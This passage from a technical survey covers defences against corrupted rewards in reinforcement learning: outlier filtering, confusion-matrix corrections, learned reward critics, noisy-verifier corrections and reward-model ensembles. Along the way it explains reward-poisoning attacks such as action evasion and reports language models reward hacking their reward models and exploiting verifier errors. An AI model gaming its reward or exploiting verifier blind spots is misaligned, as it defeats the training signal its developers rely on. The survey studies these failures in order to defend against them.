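The design of the filter does limit the possible answers. The practical version deletes a fixed share of samples in four rounds, by default 2ε in total, where ε is an upper bound on contamination that the operator must supply. (The theoretical version does not need to know ε.) At ε = 1%, the filter deletes 500 of the 25,000 steps in every batch. If corruption is spread evenly, so that each batch contains 250 corrupted steps, the false rejection rate follows from the catch rate:

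| Catch rate | Corrupted steps deleted | Clean steps deleted | False rejection rate | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 250 | 250 | 1.0% | 50% |
| 50% | 125 | 375 | 1.5% | 25% |
| 0% | 0 | 500 | 2.0% | 0% |

Even with a perfect ranking, the filter would delete one clean step for every corrupted one. In a batch with no corruption, it still deletes 2% of the steps. The match with clean TRPO suggests that deleting clean steps did little harm on the MuJoCo tasks. A task with rare successes would be a harder test. In the earlier example of an action that occasionally gives a reward of 100, the successes have the highest scores, so deleting the top 2% removes all of them and leads to the same error as the absolute loss.

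A fixed quota also works poorly when whole episodes are corrupted. A full-length episode contains 1,000 steps, so the default quota of 500 could remove at most half of a corrupted one. Either the researchers used a higher quota, the corruption was spread more evenly, or removing part of an episode was enough. Their list of settings does not include the quota. An attacker could exploit the same weakness by corrupting 10% of the episodes in every tenth batch and none in the others. The proof covers this case, because few batches can be so badly corrupted and a cap on the weights limits the damage from each, but Zhang and colleagues do not describe an experiment with this attack.

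### Why small corruptions pass, and when they do harm

On Humanoid, TRPO needed no filter at δ = 1, 2 or 4, and the filter was worst at catching these attacks, because small shifts in the gradients both do little harm and are hard to detect. Suppose an attacker shifts a share ε of the gradients by x along a direction in which genuine gradients have a standard deviation of 1. The mean moves by εx, and the variance grows by ε(1 − ε)x². At ε = 1%, a shift of 2 moves the mean by 0.02 and raises the variance by 4%, which is hard to distinguish from ordinary variation. A shift of 64 moves the mean by 0.64 and raises the variance about fortyfold.

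The same formula bounds the effect of corrupted samples that a filter misses. If the remaining gradients have a standard deviation of s, the corrupted ones among them can shift the mean by at most s√(ε/(1 − ε)), or about a tenth of s at ε = 1%. SEVER's guarantee is of order √ε for this reason, and it does not depend on the number of weights.

However, removing outliers limits only the error in each update, and an attacker who chooses the right steps can still do a lot of damage with modest false rewards. Xu, Zeng and Singh (2022), in *Efficient Reward Poisoning Attacks on Online Deep Reinforcement Learning*, criticise reward flipping as a weak attack that can give "a false sense of security". In their action evasion attack, the attacker picks an arbitrary action for each state and subtracts a fixed penalty from the reward whenever the agent takes a similar action. Once the agent has learned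 to avoid those actions, the attacker rarely has to intervene, so the attack needs only a small budget.

Xu and colleagues compared the attacks on Hopper, a simulated one-legged robot, limiting each attack to 1% of training steps. TD3, an actor-critic method, scored 3,502 without an attack, 3,157 under reward flipping and 159 under action evasion. Soft actor-critic (SAC) scored 3,496 without an attack, 3,521 under reward flipping and 2,220 under action evasion. The comparison is somewhat unfair to the earlier test, because Xu and colleagues flipped rewards without magnifying them, and their flipping attack changed every reward until it reached the limit early in training. The magnified version that Zhang and colleagues used did defeat TRPO. Xu and colleagues did not attack FPG, so it is unknown whether its filter would have stopped action evasion.

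The first of two reasons for doubt is that FPG's guarantee depends on the fraction of episodes that are corrupted, whereas this attacker's budget limits the fraction of steps. If episodes have 1,000 steps, an attacker who corrupts 1% of steps can corrupt ten in every episode, which makes ε 100%.

The practical filter deletes individual steps, but the value network learns from the total discounted reward that follows each step. If the attacker corrupts the reward at step 50 and the filter deletes only that step, the totals for steps 1 to 49 still include the false reward. At the discount factor used in the experiments, 0.995, the total for step 1 includes 78% of it. Deleting the whole episode would prevent this but would also discard more good data.

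A simple range check may work better here. The penalty on Hopper was 25 per step, while even the best policies average a reward of about 4, so reasonable limits would flag nearly every corrupted reward in this attack.

### Computing cost and other learners

SEVER needs a separate gradient for every sample, whereas ordinary training averages the loss over the batch and calculates one gradient. At four bytes per number, storing the gradients for 25,000 samples takes about 1 gigabyte for a network with 10,000 weights and 100 gigabytes for one with a million. SEVER must then find the direction in which the gradients vary most, several times per update. Zhang and colleagues reduce the work by filtering once per policy update and training the value network on the remaining samples, but they name memory and computing time as obstacles to using large networks.

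They also left open whether the filter would work with PPO or SAC, which are more widely used than TRPO. PPO is the closer fit because it also collects a fresh batch for each policy update. *On Proximal Policy Optimization's Heavy-tailed Gradients* (2021) appeared at about the same time as FPG. It replaces the average gradient in a version of PPO with a geometric median of means, which extends the median of means from single numbers to whole gradients. This method handles extreme but genuine gradients and does not account for an attacker. It also needs separate gradients, so it does not avoid that overhead.

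SAC is harder because it trains on small random batches from a replay buffer. At a contamination rate of 1%, a batch of 256 transitions contains two or three corrupted ones on average, too few to reveal a shared direction among thousands of weights. Scores would also go out of date as the networks change, so the learner would have to recalculate them each time it replays a transition.

Later work has mostly applied the idea to other settings. *On Corruption-Robustness in Performative Reinforcement Learning* (2025) studies tasks in which deploying a policy changes the environment, and robustly averages the gradients each time the learner retrains. *Robust In-Context Reinforcement Learning Under Reward Poisoning Attacks* trains a transformer to choose good actions from a history of corrupted rewards instead of filtering them, while simulated attackers adapt to it. In its tests, this agent outperformed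 learners designed to resist corruption. Neither method uses SEVER in PPO or SAC.

FPG also needs a full batch before it can filter anything. A robot that acts 20 times a second needs about 21 minutes to collect 25,000 steps. The 2025 temporal-difference method from Maity and Mitra handles rewards that arrive one after another in a single continuing run. *Online Estimation and Inference for Robust Policy Evaluation in Reinforcement Learning* (2023) also updates its estimates as data arrive, and allows the false rewards to depend on everything that has happened so far. But it notes that any learner that does not wait for a batch has very little information early in training for deciding whether a reward is an outlier.

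## Replacing the reported reward with a learned estimate

A learner can keep a transition and replace its reward with an estimate, whereas FPG deletes suspicious data. Maity and Mitra's trimmed averages need many visits to each state-action pair, but two other methods pool what they learn across states. One estimates how often each true reward turns into each false one and corrects the average accordingly, while the other trains a neural network to predict the reward from the situation. Both adjust rewards without flagging any as corrupted, so the experiments report final scores but no catch rate or false rejection rate.

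### Correcting the average with a confusion matrix

Wang, Liu and Li (2020), in *Reinforcement Learning with Perturbed Rewards*, describe the corruption with a confusion matrix C. The entry in row j and column k is the probability that a true reward Rⱼ arrives as Rₖ. The learner replaces each reported reward with a surrogate, calculated as

R̂ = C⁻¹R

where R lists the possible rewards and R̂ lists the surrogate for each.

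Suppose the rewards are +1 and −1 and noise flips 20% of them. The reported reward for a true +1 then averages 0.8 − 0.2 = 0.6. The formula replaces reported rewards of +1 and −1 with +1.67 and −1.67, so the average for a true +1 becomes 0.8 × 1.67 − 0.2 × 1.67 ≈ 1.

The surrogates have a higher variance than the reported rewards. For a true reward of +1, the variance is 1.78 for the surrogates and 0.64 for the reported rewards. If noise flips 40% of rewards, the surrogates are ±5 and their variance is 24. At 50%, the matrix has no inverse because a reported reward carries no information about the true one.

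Wang and colleagues prove that Q-learning with surrogate rewards converges to the correct values if the matrix C is known. Their upper bound on the number of samples needed grows with 1/det(C)². The determinant is 0.6 at a flip rate of 20%, so the bound is 2.8 times as high as with clean rewards. At 40%, the bound is 25 times as high. They also suggest mixing the surrogate with the reported reward, which reduces variance but adds some bias.

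With only two possible rewards, the correction often doesn't change which policy is best. Random flips bring the average reports for the two rewards closer together, but the higher reward still has the higher average report as long as the two flip rates add up to less than 1. If every episode also has the same length, the best policy under the reported rewards is also the best under the true ones.

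With three possible rewards, corruption can reverse the ranking of actions. Suppose the rewards are 0, 1.5 and 2, and a fault turns 40% of the 2s into 0s. An action that always earns 2 now has an average reported reward of 1.2, so it looks worse than one that earns 1.5. The correction raises each reported 2 to 3.33 and leaves the other reports unchanged, which restores the average to 0.6 × 3.33 = 2.

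### Estimating the matrix from repeated reports

The matrix is rarely known in advance, so Wang and colleagues estimate it by voting. For each state-action pair, the learner stores the reported rewards and treats the most frequent one as the true reward. It then counts the reports that differ from this value and pools the counts over all pairs that seem to have the same true reward. If a pair has produced six 2s and four 0s, the learner takes 2 as the true reward and counts the four 0s as false.

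The vote works only if the true reward for each pair never varies. An action that genuinely earns 2 in 60% of cases and 0 in the rest produces the same reports. Its true average reward is 1.2, but the learner would estimate 2.

The matrix also assumes that corruption depends only on the true reward. As Wang and colleagues note, Everitt and colleagues had already proved that any agent can be misled if nothing is assumed about the corruption. An attacker who falsifies every reward for one action violates the matrix's assumption, and the false reward wins the vote for that action.

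In the Atari tests, Wang and colleagues clipped rewards to −1, 0 and 1 and trained agents with PPO. Because image-based states rarely repeat exactly, the researchers treated neighbouring frames as the same state when estimating the matrix. At an error rate of 30%, correcting rewards with the estimated matrix raised the combined score on five games by 80.8%. About 70% of that gain came from Carnival, where the score rose from 920 to 4,094. On Seaquest, the score fell from 409 to 262, although correcting with the true matrix raised it to 728. The researchers usually trained three agents per setting, so some of these differences may be due to chance.

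They also tested the method on CartPole, in which an agent balances a pole on a cart and receives a reward of 1 for every step. With surrogate rewards, deep Q-networks reached the maximum score of 200 even at high error rates. However, every false reward in this test was −1, a value the task never gives, so a simple range check would have caught them all.

### Predicting the reward from the situation

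The surrogate depends only on the reported number, so a reported +1 gets the same correction in a state where +1 is routine as in one where it is impossible. The Distributional Reward Critic from Chen and colleagues also uses the state, the action and the next state. It is a neural network that takes these as input and, unlike an ordinary critic, predicts only the immediate reward. Similar situations tend to have similar rewards, so the network can learn from states that the agent visits only once.

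The method divides the range of rewards into equal bins, and the network gives each bin a probability. It trains on the reported rewards, false ones included. If the true bin is also the most frequent one among the reports, a well-trained network gives it the highest probability. The learner then moves the reported reward into that bin:

r̂ = r + (ŷ − y)ℓ

Here r is the reported reward, y is its bin, ŷ is the bin to which the network assigns the highest probability, and ℓ is the width of a bin.

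Suppose rewards range from 0 to 6 and there are six bins of width 1, numbered 0 to 5. A true reward of 1.3 is reported as 4.3, which falls in bin 4, but the network predicts bin 1. The learner therefore uses 4.3 + (1 − 4) × 1 = 1.3. The recovery is exact because the corruption shifted the reward by a whole number of bins, as Chen and colleagues assume. If the reward had been reported as 4.8, the learner would have used 1.8 instead of the true 1.3. A reward already in the predicted bin is left unchanged.

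The same formula can distort a genuine reward. If the agent earns 4.3 for the first time and the network still predicts bin 1, the learner changes the reward to 1.3.

To reduce this risk, Chen and colleagues changed the loss. Ordinary cross-entropy is −log p(y), where p(y) is the probability the network gave to the reported bin. It treats all wrong bins alike, so the network tends to favour the most common one. Their ordinal cross-entropy multiplies this loss by

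1 + |ŷ − y|/(n − 1)

where n is the number of bins. With six bins, a report one bin away from the prediction has a weight of 1.2 and a report five bins away has a weight of 2, so a rare high reward changes the network more. In HalfCheetah, the average score over 12 noise settings was 851.5 with ordinary cross-entropy and 2,127.3 with the ordinal version. The weight rises for distant false reports too, but these do little harm if they are scattered over many bins.

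The order of training also matters. In each epoch the agent collects 4,000 steps, trains the reward network on them, and replaces the reported rewards with the network's estimates. It updates the critic and the policy only after this, so the critic never trains on the reported rewards.

### Choosing the number of bins and their limits

In the example, three bins of width 2 would have turned the reported 4.3 into 0.3, because the corruption moved the reward by 3 and the learner can only move it back by multiples of 2. More bins reduce this error but leave fewer examples for each bin. The best number of bins is the number of intervals the corruption uses, which is normally unknown.

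The General Distributional Reward Critic (GDRC) estimates the number of bins by training several networks with different numbers of bins and comparing their losses. Suppose rewards range from 0 to 3, and a true reward of 0.3 arrives as 0.3 in 80% of cases, as 1.3 in 10% and as 2.3 in 10%. The lowest possible cross-entropy loss is 0 with one bin, 0.33 with two and 0.64 with three. Three bins already separate the three outcomes, so adding more leaves the loss at 0.64. In each epoch, GDRC adds a vote for the number of bins at which the loss seems to level off. Older votes count for less, and the network with the most votes supplies the replacement rewards. GDRC uses the ensemble only to choose the number of bins and does not treat disagreement among the networks as a sign of corruption.

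GDRC also estimates the lowest and highest reward, using the 1st and 99th percentiles of the rewards reported in the last 20 epochs, or 80,000 steps. The window matters because a HalfCheetah agent earns low rewards for a long time before it improves. In a comparison with clean rewards, the agent scored 1,667.9 on average over 50 runs when the limits were based on all past data. With limits based on recent data it scored 2,698.0, and plain PPO scored 2,621.2. The outdated limits alone therefore lowered the average score by 38%.

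The number of rewards needed to raise the upper limit, the 99th percentile, makes the size of the loss easier to understand. After 400 epochs the learner has seen 1.6 million rewards, and about 16,000 of them must exceed the old limit before it rises. With the 20-epoch window, 800 are enough.

A short window also makes it easier for an attacker to move the limit. If 2% of recent rewards are a false 1,000, the 99th percentile is 1,000, and with ten bins all the ordinary rewards may fall into the lowest one. Sparse rewards have the opposite problem. If successes make up fewer than 1% of recent rewards, their reward lies above the upper limit and has no bin. The simulated robots that Chen and colleagues used earn some reward at every step, and the false rewards in their main tests stayed within the normal range, so neither problem would have shown up.

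### Results on simulated robots

Chen and colleagues tested the methods on four simulated robots in MuJoCo, with rewards divided into 6, 10 or 16 intervals. They moved 10%, 30%, 50% or 70% of the rewards into other intervals. In each of the 48 resulting settings, they trained 50 agents with each method. They counted a method as tied for best if its score was within 5% of the top score.

The version given the number of intervals and the reward limits was best or tied in 44 settings, compared with 11 for the best baseline. GDRC, which has to infer them, was also best or tied in 44, compared with 12 for the best baseline. In both comparisons, the best baseline was a network that predicts the average reported reward. Averaging smooths out random variation but keeps any bias, while the most likely interval can be unbiased even when half the reports are false.

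The scores for HalfCheetah show both how well this works and where it stops working:

| Rewards moved | PPO, 6 intervals | GDRC, 6 intervals | PPO, 16 intervals | GDRC, 16 intervals |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 2,535 | 2,514 | 2,391 | 2,567 |
| 30% | 1,552 | 2,612 | 1,815 | 2,554 |
| 50% | 821 | 2,392 | 834 | 2,496 |
| 70% | −99 | 540 | 165 | 2,054 |

Wang and colleagues' correction did worse than plain PPO in some of these tests, even when given the true confusion matrix. With six intervals and 10% of rewards moved, it scored 1,645 on HalfCheetah. Chen and colleagues suggest this is because the correction cannot use the situation to reduce the noise and because its results depend on a scaling factor, which they left at 1.

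In clean environments, GDRC roughly matched PPO on HalfCheetah, Walker2d and Reacher, so replacing the reward seems to have lost little genuine signal there. GDRC scored well above PPO on Hopper, but this is weak evidence for the quality of the estimates, because PPO also did better on Hopper with mild noise than without it, probably because the noise made the agent explore more. Training took 34 minutes per run instead of 26.

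GDRC helps less when the noise preserves the order of the rewards. In one test, Chen and colleagues replaced between 10% and 40% of rewards with random numbers from −1 to 1. These average zero, so at 40% every average reward shrinks to 60% of its true value and the best policy stays the same. Their summary table lists HalfCheetah scores of 2,332.2 for GDRC and 2,778.6 for PPO, but the GDRC figure is probably a mistake, because the four detailed scores behind it average 2,783.8, which would make the result a tie. The evidence of a loss is firmer on Reacher, a simulated arm, where GDRC scored −10.9 and PPO −9.2 under mild Gaussian noise.

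### When the most frequent report is false

Uneven noise explains the bottom row of the table. If 70% of rewards move and spread evenly over five other intervals, each of those receives 14%, and the true one is still the most frequent at 30%. The noise in these tests was random and uneven, so a single false interval could receive more than 30%. The network would then learn the false reward and apply it consistently. With 15 other intervals, the false reports are usually spread more thinly. Supplying the number of intervals did not help, as the version with that information scored −3 in the six-interval test.

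In the earlier example with rewards of 0, 1.5 and 2, suppose the fault turns 60% of the 2s into 0s instead of 40%. A learner given the confusion matrix can still correct the average by replacing each reported 2 with 5, but one that uses the most frequent report as its estimate will set the action's reward to 0.

The accuracy of a learned estimate in a given situation depends on the share of reports that are false there, which can be far higher than the overall contamination rate. The action evasion attack from Xu and colleagues corrupts at most 1% of training steps, but nearly every report for the actions it penalises is false, so a reward network would learn the penalty as if it were part of the task.

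Predicting the most likely bin can also erase genuine rare successes, as the absolute loss does. But the network has an advantage over a robust loss because it takes the next state as input. If success is visible in that state, such as a ball behind the goal line, the network can learn a separate prediction for it.

### Correcting unreliable verifiers for language models

Developers train many language models on problems whose answers a computer can check. A verifier gives a reward of 1 to answers it accepts and 0 to the rest. It may compare the answer with a reference, run code against tests, or use another language model to judge it. *Checking the Checkers* (Gupta and Joshi, 2026) surveys 58 studies of verifier errors. In one, a rule-based maths checker rejected 10.4% of correct answers (false negatives) and accepted no incorrect ones (false positives). A language model that judged the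 same kind of problem rejected 16.2% of correct answers and accepted 33.6% of incorrect ones.

Since there are only two rewards, the confusion matrix comes down to two numbers: the false-positive rate ρ⁺ and the false-negative rate ρ⁻. El Mansouri, Izzati and colleagues (2025), in *Noise-corrected GRPO*, replace the verifier's reward r with

r̂ = (r − ρ⁺) / (1 − ρ⁺ − ρ⁻)

which is Wang and colleagues' surrogate for rewards of 0 and 1. To estimate the rates, they set aside 20% of the training problems. They altered half of the correct answers, for instance by changing the numbers, and counted the reward model's mistakes on both halves. For one reward model, AceMath-7B-RM, ρ⁺ was 0.020 and ρ⁻ was 0.392. An accepted answer therefore earns 1.67 and a rejected one −0.03.

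The usual training method, group relative policy optimization (GRPO), cancels this correction. In place of a critic, GRPO has the model write several answers to each question, subtracts the group's average reward from each answer's reward, and divides by the standard deviation. Rewards of 1, 1, 0 and 0 become 1, 1, −1 and −1, and so do corrected rewards of 1.67, 1.67, −0.03 and −0.03. El Mansouri and colleagues therefore either replace the standard deviation with an estimate of what it would be for error-free rewards or use Dr. GRPO, a variant that skips the division.

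They trained two small models with Dr. GRPO, on grade-school maths (GSM8K) and on programming problems (APPS):

| Task | Reward model | ρ⁺ / ρ⁻ | Trained model | Uncorrected | Corrected |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Maths | AceMath-7B-RM | 0.020 / 0.392 | Llama-3.2-1B | 52.52% | 59.21% |
| Maths | AceMath-7B-RM | 0.020 / 0.392 | Qwen3-0.6B | 70.90% | 73.20% |
| Maths | Llama3.1-8B-ORM | 0.216 / 0.324 | Llama-3.2-1B | 63.98% | 68.50% |
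| Maths | Llama3.1-8B-ORM | 0.216 / 0.324 | Qwen3-0.6B | 72.61% | 74.88% |
| Code | RM-Mistral-7B | 0.53 / 0.233 | Qwen3-0.6B | 9.01% | 10.50% |
| Code | RM-Mistral-7B | 0.53 / 0.233 | Llama-3.2-1B | 8.55% | 8.68% |

Accuracy rose in every case, but the reason is less clear than it appears from the formula. Subtracting the group average removes the −ρ⁺ term, so with AceMath the correction multiplies every answer's score by 1/0.588, or 1.70, and cannot change which answers the update favours. Training also penalises moving away from the original model, and the larger scores reduce the relative weight of that penalty. Under plain gradient descent, dividing the penalty's weight by 1.70 and multiplying the step size by 1.70 would have the same effect without any correction.

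One of their tests with artificial errors fits this explanation. With ρ⁺ = 0.1 and ρ⁻ = 0.2, Llama-3.2-1B scored 59.84% without the correction, 71.04% with it, and 65.69% when the rewards contained no errors. Undoing the errors cannot by itself explain why the model scored higher with the correction than with error-free rewards.

Chance may also account for some of the gains. El Mansouri and colleagues ran GRPO with corrected rewards but kept the ordinary standard deviation, which by their own argument cancels the correction. This version should therefore make practically the same updates as GRPO with uncorrected rewards, but with one reward model its accuracy was 72.82%, compared with 76.47% for uncorrected rewards. The gap of 3.65 points more likely reflects variation between runs, although they take it as evidence that the standard deviation needs adjusting too. The gap is larger than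 four of the six gains in the table.

Cai, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable yet Noisy Rewards under Imperfect Verifiers*, derive a similar correction and a second one that needs only the false-negative rate. They estimate that rate during training by having a small language model recheck some of the answers the rule-based verifier rejected. According to Gupta and Joshi, rechecking about 10% of rejections is enough, and with real verifiers the gain over uncorrected rewards was 1.2 to 2.8 points.

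### What rescaling cannot repair

The determinant of the two-by-two confusion matrix, 1 − ρ⁺ − ρ⁻, also sets the direction of learning. *Rate or Fate?* (2026) shows that training favours correct answers if the determinant is positive, drifts if it is zero and favours wrong answers if it is negative. In this theory, random errors that leave the determinant positive slow learning without changing where it ends, so more computing power should make up for them.

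Experiments have not confirmed this. *Quantifying Empirical Compute-Supervision Tradeoffs in RLVR* reports that, for small Qwen models trained with artificial verifier errors, the accuracy gap persisted even when the models generated many more answers per question. The penalty for moving away from the original model may partly explain this. El Mansouri and colleagues prove that, with a fixed penalty, errors lower the accuracy at which training settles, however long it lasts.

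A harder problem is that real errors are often tied to particular questions. If the reference answer to a question is wrong, the verifier rejects every correct answer and accepts the wrong one that matches the reference. Repeating the check does not help, because a rule-based verifier always gives the same result for the same answer. The voting method from Wang and colleagues would therefore find no disagreement and estimate an error rate of zero.

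Zhu and Kang (2026), in *Noisy Data is Destructive to Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards*, tested Cai and colleagues' second correction on errors of this kind. They trained a maths model on data in which half the reference answers were mistakes the model itself had made. Although they supplied the true error rates, the correction did not consistently improve on ordinary GRPO. They also had people check 600 database questions and found errors in 62% of the reference answers. Models trained with Cai and colleagues' method on the uncorrected questions were 5.1% to 16.3% less accurate than models trained on the repaired ones.

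The problem was not visible in the training reward. When all the maths references were wrong, the model received 149% more reward on average than with correct references, because it was rewarded for mistakes it already tended to make.

Moya, Thornley and Lin (2026) prove a general version of this in *Verifier Errors in RLVR*. A complete record of the answers, verdicts and updates is not enough to tell which accepted answers are wrong, because the record would look the same if all of them were right. Any alarm based on the record therefore goes off equally often whether or not some accepted answers are wrong. Finding the errors takes additional information, such as an audit of some of the accepted answers.

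The calibration set that El Mansouri and colleagues use provides this kind of information, but only before training and only for answers with deliberately inserted mistakes. A model in training makes different mistakes, and it may learn which ones the verifier accepts. Gupta and Joshi cite a verifier, measured outside training, whose false-positive rate rose from 32% to 83% as the models it judged became stronger. If its false-negative rate were 20% throughout, 1 − ρ⁺ − ρ⁻ would fall from 0.48 to −0.03. A correction calibrated at the start would keep multiplying rewards by about 2.1, even though those rewards would now push the model toward wrong answers. Gupta and Joshi recommend measuring both error rates on the model's own answers at the start and end of training.

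## Using disagreement among reward models as a warning

Measuring a verifier's errors requires people who know the right answers, and many tasks have no verifier. Disagreement between reward models is a warning sign that is easier to obtain. If five models score the same answer and one score is far above the rest, at least one model is wrong. This method can miss errors that all five models share.

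### How an answer earns a score it does not deserve

No program can check whether a reply is helpful or a summary is clear. Developers instead show people two answers to the same prompt and ask which is better. They then train a reward model, usually a language model with an extra layer that outputs a single number, to predict these choices. In the standard formula, the Bradley-Terry model, the probability that people prefer answer A to answer B is

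1 / (1 + exp(−(r(A) − r(B))))

where r is the reward model's score. A gap of 1 between the two scores corresponds to a probability of 73%, and a gap of 3 to 95%.

Next, the language model writes answers to new prompts, the reward model scores them, and PPO or a similar algorithm makes high-scoring answers more likely. Researchers call this reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). Developers usually subtract a KL penalty from the score, which grows as the language model moves away from its original behaviour. Best-of-n sampling requires no further training. The language model writes n answers to a prompt, and the system returns the one the reward model scores highest.

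These scores can be wrong even without a sensor failure or an attack, because the reward model learned from a limited set of comparisons and the language model may write answers unlike any in that set. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) describes repetitive, wordy or stylistically exaggerated outputs that score well but that people rate poorly. In an example from *From Curiosity to Caution* (2026), a reward model ranked a wrong maths answer at the 99.8th percentile of all the answers it scored. The answer was long and full of reasoning steps, like many good ones.

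Picking the highest-scoring answer makes the problem worse, because it favours answers whose scores are too high. Errors that would cancel in an average then become a bias. Suppose 32 answers are equally good and the scoring errors are independent, with a standard deviation of 1. The highest score will be about 2.1 too high on average, and with 12,500 answers it will be about 3.9 too high. Training has a similar effect, called overoptimisation, which is a form of reward hacking. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* describes how the reward model's score typically keeps rising while people's actual preference for the answers levels off and may then fall.

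### Rules for combining the scores

An ensemble for this purpose is a set of reward models, often five, that score every answer. Suppose the five scores for answer A are 3.0, 0.4, 0.5, 0.3 and 0.6, and those for answer B are 0.7, 0.8, 0.9, 0.6 and 0.7. The choice of rule decides which answer the language model learns to prefer:

| Rule | Answer A | Answer B | Preferred |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mean | 0.96 | 0.74 | A |
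| Median | 0.50 | 0.70 | B |
| Minimum | 0.30 | 0.60 | B |
| Mean minus 0.5 × variance | 0.43 | 0.73 | B |
| Mean minus standard deviation | −0.06 | 0.64 | B |
| Mean, but reject if the standard deviation exceeds 0.5 | Rejected | 0.74 | B |

If the 3.0 is a mistake, A is worth about 0.45 and only the mean gives the wrong result. *A Unifying Lens on Reward Uncertainty in RLHF* (2026) describes the idea behind the more cautious rules as pessimism, which means the learner should use a lower value when the reward is less certain.

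Pessimism is harmful when the unusual score is the right one. If A deserves 3.0 and only one member gives it that score, every cautious rule undervalues it. Taking the minimum also lets one low-scoring member determine the result. The variance penalty depends on the scale of the scores, because doubling every score doubles the mean but quadruples the variance.

The members' scores must also be comparable. Training on comparisons determines only the differences between scores for answers to the same prompt, so one member could add 5 to every score for a prompt and still fit the data equally well. The five members would then appear to disagree about answers that they rank identically. Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues (2023), in *Helping or Herding?*, prevented this by adding a small penalty that pulls the sum of the two scores in each training pair toward zero.

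### What ensembles gained in tests

*Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization* (Coste, Anwar et al., 2023) reported the first systematic test of ensembles on language models. The researchers replaced human judges with a "gold" reward model of 7 billion parameters, whose scores they treated as the truth. They then trained smaller reward models, of 7 million, 44 million and 1.3 billion parameters, on 46,000 pairs of answers labelled by the gold model. Each ensemble had five members trained on the same data from different random seeds. In some runs the researchers reversed 25% of the labels, because human annotators often disagree at about that rate.

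In best-of-n sampling with up to 12,500 answers per prompt, ensembles of the 44-million-parameter reward models improved the final gold score by about 30% over the average single model. With noisy labels, the gain was about 75%. Overoptimisation did not occur in either case when the ensemble used its minimum score or a variance penalty, but it did occur with the mean score when labels were noisy. Ensembles of four models worked about as well as those of five, and noticeably better than those of three.

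Overoptimisation was harder to prevent with PPO. Without a KL penalty, the cautious rules only reduced it. Adding a small penalty with a weight of 0.01 stopped it with no visible loss in performance. With a single reward model, the penalty needed a weight of 0.2, which restricted the language model so much that its final score fell.

Coste and colleagues also tracked the variance among the members' scores during PPO. With noisy labels, the variance grew about 2.5-fold when the language model trained on the mean score and about 20% when it trained with the variance penalty. Training on the mean therefore led to answers on which the members disagreed more, as the method assumes.

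The gold model makes this test easier than real use. The small models learn to imitate the gold model, so if the gold model overrates long answers and they copy that mistake, the test counts their scores as correct. The reward models also stayed fixed, unlike those in systems that keep retraining on feedback from live users.

Eisenstein and colleagues used human preferences for two of their three tasks. They pretrained five T5 language models from scratch at each of three sizes (220 million, 770 million and 3 billion parameters), then fine-tuned each one five times, which gave 25 reward models per size and task. This let them compare ensembles whose members shared their pretraining with ensembles whose members did not. In best-of-n sampling on a summarisation task, they measured how often a larger reward model scored the chosen summary above one from the original language model:

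| Reward at 3 billion parameters | Win rate |
|---|---|
| Single model (average) | 85.3% |
| Five members, same pretraining | 87.3% |
| Five members, different pretraining | 90% |

How an ensemble combined its reward models' scores mattered less than which models it contained. Taking the mean usually performed best or close to it, while taking the minimum did worse overall than the alternatives. During reinforcement learning, overoptimisation was most common with single reward models and least common with ensembles whose members differed in pretraining, though it still occurred with those ensembles.

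*Evaluator Ensembles Under Reward Hacking* (Afrin and Shihab, 2026), a more recent comparison, found smaller gains. Five judges scored 32 answers to each of 120 grade-school maths questions. The answers came from a very small language model that was right about 3% of the time. The answer with the highest mean score was correct for 10% of the questions, 2.8 percentage points more than with an average single judge. No other rule clearly beat the mean. About 37% of the questions had at least one correct answer among the 32, so the ensemble failed on most of the questions it could have got right.

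All three studies measure the quality of the resulting answers. None reports a catch rate or a false rejection rate for disagreement itself, although Coste and colleagues had a gold score to check each answer against.

Running five reward models takes a lot of computing power, so researchers have tried sharing parts between members. *Scalable Ensembling For Mitigating Reward Overoptimisation* (2024) puts three output layers on one model of 1.3 billion parameters and reports about the same gold score as with three separate models. According to *UMM-RM* (2025), which reviews such designs, giving each member its own small set of adapter weights (LoRA) resists reward hacking better than giving it only its own output layer. *Uncertainty-Aware Reward Modeling for Stable RLHF* (2026) drops the ensemble and trains one reward model that also estimates its own uncertainty, which the learner uses to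 give less weight to answers whose rewards are uncertain. The drawback of sharing is that members with mostly the same weights are more likely to make the same mistakes.

### When every member makes the same mistake

Eisenstein and colleagues identified five behaviors that language models developed during training and that no ensemble prevented. The assistant models answered in lists more often. In the human preference data, about 8% of both the preferred and the rejected answers were lists, but after training with the ensemble, roughly 50% of the models' answers were. Summaries doubled in length and copied much longer passages from the source. When the reward was for factual accuracy, summaries instead became shorter and left out numbers, since a summary with few claims contains few errors.

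In each case, all the members rewarded the habit. The researchers' explanation is that members differ most about answers near the boundary between good and bad, where the training data are ambiguous. Far from the data, the members can all make the same mistake by extending the same pattern. If slightly longer summaries were slightly better in the training data, every member may give very long ones very high scores.

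Afrin and Shihab prove that disagreement cannot reveal such errors. In a simple version of their model, member j scores an answer as

score = q + c + uⱼ

where q is the answer's true quality, c an error that all members share, and uⱼ an error of that member alone. With J members, the variance of the error in the mean score is Var(c) + Var(u)/J. The expected disagreement is Var(u) × (J − 1)/J, which does not contain c at all. Adding members shrinks the second part of the error and leaves the first untouched.

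If five reward models all score an answer at about 3.0, its true reward may be 3.0, or it may be 0.5 and the models share an error of 2.5. Telling the two cases apart requires outside evidence or an assumption about how the models err, as with the verifier errors that Moya and colleagues studied.

Under the same model, an extra member may add little. If the members' errors have an average correlation of ρ, J members reduce the error as much as J/(1 + (J − 1)ρ) independent ones would. In one of Afrin and Shihab's tests, four judges were equivalent to about 1.5 independent judges, which corresponds to ρ ≈ 0.56. At that correlation, even an unlimited number of judges would be equivalent to only 1.8. The figure of 1.5 may be somewhat too low because the researchers had to use another learned judge as the standard of quality, and they show that random errors in the standard look exactly like an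 error shared by all the members.

Varying the pretraining helps partly. *Reward Models Inherit Value Biases from Pretraining* (2026) traces differences between reward models to the language models they were built on, and finds that these differences persist when the preference data are the same. Ensemble members built on different language models should therefore make somewhat different mistakes, which fits the 90% win rate above. But the five T5 models that Eisenstein and colleagues trained still shared the five habits. Those models differed only in their random seed and in which part of a common text collection they were trained on, so members with different architectures and preference data might share fewer. Afrin and Shihab audited judges from three model families but did not compare ensembles drawn from one family with ensembles drawn from several.

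### How often disagreement is a false alarm

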